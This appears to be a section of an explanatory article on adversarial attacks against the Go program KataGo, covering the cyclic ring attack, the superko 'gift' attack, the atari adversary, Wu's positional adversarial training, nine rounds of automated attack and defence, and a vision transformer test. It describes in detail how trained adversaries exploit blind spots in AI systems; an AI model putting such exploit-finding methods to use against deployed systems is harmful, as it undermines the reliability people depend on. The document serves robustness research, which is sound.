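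### Starting games from ring-shaped groups

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of its self-play games start from positions with a cyclic group already on the board, a method called positional adversarial training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the first positions were hand-written and followed the cyclic adversary's strategy. More came from arrangements that online players discovered.

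The sources give different figures for the share of games. A forum member who announced the change in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* put it at roughly 0.08 percent, or one game in 1,250. FAR AI's page *Early adversarial training* gives about 0.1 percent. In early 2023, Wu wrote "a few tenths of a percent" in a comment under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. According to Tseng and colleagues, the share started at 0.08 percent and grew as new positions came in. That would reconcile the figures, but much of the growth must then have happened in the two months between the change and Wu's comment.

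Even the highest figure is far smaller than the 70 percent Wu had used for Problem 120, but that network only had to master one problem, while KataGo had to stay strong at ordinary Go. In a post that luigi quoted, Wu called the new training a "very early experiment". He explained that the adversary made it much easier to generate examples.

The learning starts near the final capture and works backward. When a ring is one move from capture, a very short search finds the capture, so games from that position soon end with the right result and the network learns to evaluate it correctly. Twenty moves earlier, the same network still evaluates the ring as safe. Neither side attacks or defends it, and the network learns little about the danger from the game's result. Once the network evaluates the late positions correctly, a search from slightly earlier can reach one of them and find the threat.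 The policy then learns the moves that lead there, and the next network can learn about positions a little further back.

In February 2023, Wu described this process in RobertJasiek's thread about Pelrine's wins. He wrote that KataGo's latest network had improved a lot, but mostly in positions not too many moves from the capture. He thought an opponent who made the capture inevitable much earlier could probably still win, and he expected the current version to be "still quite exploitable".

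In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, Wu compared the two most recent networks, about the 21st and 22nd since the change. In a position where the ring had a large eye, the older network needed roughly 5,000 visits to find the right attacking move, and the newer one needed about 500. Wu thought the network could not have learned this move sooner, because it first had to learn the sequence that follows. The attacker has to fill liberties, let the defender capture three stones, play back into the middle of the space they leave, and continue filling liberties. The network must also recognise throughout that the attacker can kill the ring.

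This also helps explain why enormous searches had failed before the fix. Wu pointed out that if the network misjudges several consecutive moves, even 10 million visits may not be enough. For example, if four necessary moves each receive one playout in a hundred, only about one playout in 100 million will follow the whole sequence.

The improvement was uneven. Another post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, very probably also by Wu, presented test positions and graphs of how successive networks judged them. The policy was learning faster than the value. In one group of tests every ring was safe, so KataGo should have given the ring's owner a more than 90 percent chance of winning, but its estimates varied widely. Many fell sharply partway through the training because, according to the post, the network had "over-learned" that rings die.

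A reader asked whether this was just a series of patches. The reply, probably also by Wu, gave reasons for both answers. The estimates for many test positions rose and fell together, which suggests that the network was learning something the positions had in common. But a ring changes even which shapes count as eyes, so one insight could hardly cover every case. The reply also compared KataGo to an amateur who practises a type of problem, plays several hundred games without seeing it, and might well miss it the next time it appears in a slightly different form.

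### New attacks on the retrained KataGo

The training worked well against the original cyclic adversary, which had inspired it. *Early adversarial training* reports that a KataGo network from May 2023 won 94.1 percent of 2,000 games against that adversary without search. FAR.AI's researchers then trained the adversary further against this network. The retrained version won 47 percent of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and seven of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

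Tseng and colleagues next attacked the strongest network from December 2023, which had trained on rings for a year. They continued training the May adversary for 1,098 GPU-days, against newer KataGo networks as they came out. The resulting adversary won 65 percent of its games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. Including the training inherited from earlier adversaries, it took 13 percent as much computation to train as KataGo.

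Wu's fix had clearly made the attack harder. Before it, the cyclic adversary had won 72 percent of its games even at 10 million visits. The new adversary also built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and the researchers suspected that the training had left fewer shapes that worked. *Positional adversarial training* reports that Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the attack before he won at 512 visits. His decisive threat also threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring. KataGo gave up the tail, which left it one more chance to save the ring, but then played elsewhere.

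#### The gift attack

The researchers also found a weakness that did not involve rings. They took an early version of the cyclic adversary, from before it had learned to attack rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones at a disastrous moment. This gift attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, and its training used 6 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

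The attack depends on superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position. For example, suppose A, B and C are adjacent points in a row. KataGo has a stone on B, and A and C are empty.

1. KataGo plays on A for no good reason, which leaves its two stones with a single liberty at C.
2. The adversary plays on C and captures both.
3. KataGo would like to play on B again and capture the stone on C. But this would leave one KataGo stone on B and nothing on A or C, exactly as before the gift, so superko forbids it.

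KataGo has to play somewhere else first, and unless that move makes a serious threat, the adversary completes a second eye, saving a large group that should have been dead. In one game on the researchers' website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. It first gave away two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. A gift at move 344 brought one dead group back to life, and another at move 366 decided the game.

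The attack depends on positional superko, which forbids repeating an arrangement of stones regardless of whose turn it is. Situational superko forbids the repetition only when the same player is to move. It would allow the recapture, because it was KataGo's turn before the gift and would be the adversary's turn after the recapture. KataGo's network receives the rules as input, along with a mark on any move that superko currently forbids. At the time of the gift, however, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away and not yet marked, so the network has to predict that it will be forbidden.

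Pelrine reproduced the attack too, but only against KataGo with one visit. He prepared three places where KataGo might give stones away, and it did so disastrously in two of them. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He could still set up the positions, but KataGo no longer gave the stones away.

#### The second round of fixes

The researchers told Wu about both attacks. He checked older networks and found that they also misjudged the gift positions, so the flaw was probably not new. In February 2024 he added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then tested a network from May 2024 and trained another cyclic adversary against it. This adversary builds a larger, more elongated ring.

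| Adversary | KataGo's visits | Wins against December 2023 network | Wins against May 2024 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic, trained against 2023 networks | 4,096 | 65% | 3% |
| Gift | 512 | 91% | 0% |
| Cyclic with larger ring, trained against May 2024 network | 65,536 | 35% | 56% |

The added positions almost eliminated the attacks they came from, and they worked faster than the first ones had in 2022 and 2023. But they did not protect KataGo against the larger ring. Training the adversary that used it took only 293 GPU-days more than the May 2023 adversary, and it was still improving when the researchers stopped. Pelrine found the larger ring much easier to use, and beat the December 2023 network with it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

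At the scale Wu used, the training gave fairly narrow protection. KataGo learned more than the exact positions it had practised, since it could beat the original adversary in whole games, but a modest change to the ring was enough to defeat it again.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu added new positions by hand after people had found them. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process. They trained the KataGo network from June 2022, which had no special training on rings, against the original cyclic adversary. Then they trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds. The defending network played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary, a far higher share than in Wu's fix, and the rest against itself.

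At 256 visits, each defending network quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it trained on, and it generally remained strong against the earlier ones. But the ninth adversary beat the final network in 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Training that adversary took about a quarter as much computation as training the network. The June 2022 network beat the final one in 66 percent of games when both used 4,096 visits, so the defence also seems to have reduced general strength somewhat.

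All nine adversaries attacked rings, but they varied what was inside. One put a small living group there, another a very large one, and some later ones used ko fights. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against all of them, usually by capturing the group inside the ring before losing the ring. The networks did not apply what they had learned from one attack to the others as easily as a person would.

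To test the final network, the researchers trained an adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. They named it after atari, the Go term for a group with only one liberty left, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state. It leads KataGo to build a ring that includes bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These are normally secure because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner can connect on the other. Late in the game, the adversary threatens to split one of the joints. KataGo should capture some of the stones in atari, but it connects the joint and loses the entire ring on the next move.

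The atari adversary was trained for 1,401 GPU-days, using about 5 percent of the computation that went into the network it attacked. It won 81 percent of games when that network used 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Another new adversary, which passes on its first few turns, fell from 91 percent to 5 percent over the same range. More search therefore greatly weakened these two attacks, but the ninth adversary's results show that others still worked at much higher visits.

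The nine rounds of attack took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the nine rounds of defence. The researchers thought that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, but building it would require a way to find attacks with much less compute.

### The vision transformer and the convolution explanation

With their remaining defence, the researchers tested Wu's idea that convolutional networks count liberties repeatedly around a ring. They replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small squares and lets each one take in information directly from all the others.

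They trained this network from scratch through self-play for 563 GPU-days and estimated that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals. FAR AI reports that one win was a rematch in which the professional Ryan Li agreed to avoid a particular pattern.

The transformer still misjudged rings, even on boards as small as 11 by 11. The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After about 400 more GPU-days of training, a new version won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. In total, training this adversary took more than four times as much computation as training the transformer, but most of that was for its earlier training against KataGo.

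Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution does not cause the weakness and suspected self-play instead. A program that trains only against an opponent that plays as it does may never learn that its way of judging groups fails on rings. They acknowledged that a much deeper transformer might do better.

The experiment does not rule out that convolution contributes to KataGo's weakness, since two kinds of network could make similar mistakes for different reasons.

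Later work suggests that the type of network makes some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In a test based on 24 of the cyclic adversary's games, the mixed network reduced the attack's success rate from about 70 percent to 24 percent. The test used existing games, so a new adversary trained against the mixed network might do considerably better.

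### Wu's reply, June 2024

FAR.AI's researchers summarised their results on LessWrong in *Beyond the Board*. In the comments, the writer gwern withdrew his earlier guess that convolution caused the vulnerability. He suggested that the gift and atari attacks might instead work by delaying the disastrous outcome until it was too many moves ahead for the network to predict.

Wu, who had given the researchers feedback on a draft, replied that the atari attack and the attack on the transformer were both still cyclic attacks. He thought it mattered little which variant a particular adversary used. Fights around a ring differ in many ways. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none, and its connections may be solid or loose. The group inside may be dead, alive or unsettled. The ring may be racing an outside group for liberties, trying to make eyes, or both. These four features allow 54 combinations,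 before counting the size of the ring, the number of liberties on each side and any ko fights.

Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play explores them reasonably well. Rings are so rare in self-play that many flaws remain in how the network plays them, and Wu thought too little of what it learns from ordinary races carries over. An adversary doesn't need to find all these flaws. It probably finds one or two mostly by chance and then concentrates on them.

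This explains the results since 2022 well. Each new adversary found a slightly different ring, and training against that ring left the network vulnerable to others. The explanation also makes the transformer's failure less surprising, because a different network still has few rings to learn from.

Wu considered the gift attack a separate and very interesting problem. He disagreed that it involved looking far ahead, because the network misses something only two or three moves away, which is also why search corrects it more easily. His best guess was that the network overgeneralises. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 percent of positions, and shapes like the gift occur fairly often in real games where they are harmless. The network may therefore have learned to ignore the rule even in the rare case where it decides the game. When Wu changed the superko rule in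 the gift positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. This is good evidence that the network ignores the rule there, but it does not prove how it came to do so.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In an interview that Go Magic published on 23 March 2026, Wu said the weakness was "still unsolved" as a research problem. The interview may have taken place somewhat earlier. He said that adding examples by hand mostly works, and that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But some unusual combination of ring size, eyes and liberties will still defeat it. He said that networks seem to need examples of nearly every variation, while people can often grasp the idea from a few. This is less hopeful than the suggestion in November 2022 that a program might learn such weaknesses one at a time until no obvious ones remained. Wu does not appear to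 have spoken publicly about AI risk or AI policy.

In May 2024 KataGo's training run introduced a larger convolutional network, which the attackers did not test because testing it would have required reworking their software. KataGo 1.16.4, released in October 2025, added an experimental cache for people who analyse games. Once a user has explored a position that KataGo misjudged, the program can apply the corrected evaluation when the user returns to earlier moves. This helps with blind spots that someone has already noticed, but it does not change the network.

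The largest change came in the summer of 2026. According to KataGo's training website, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, was the first official version to support transformers, which were stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. The project began moving self-play to them in late August. By November the strongest network with a reliable rating was a transformer, and volunteers had contributed more than 106 million training games since 2020. The developers thought training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

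The attacks from 2024 predate these networks. FAR.AI's experiment gives good reason to doubt that a transformer architecture alone makes a network safe. But FAR.AI's network had less than 2 percent as much training as KataGo's had at the time, so its results are weak evidence of how often an adversary could beat the new networks.
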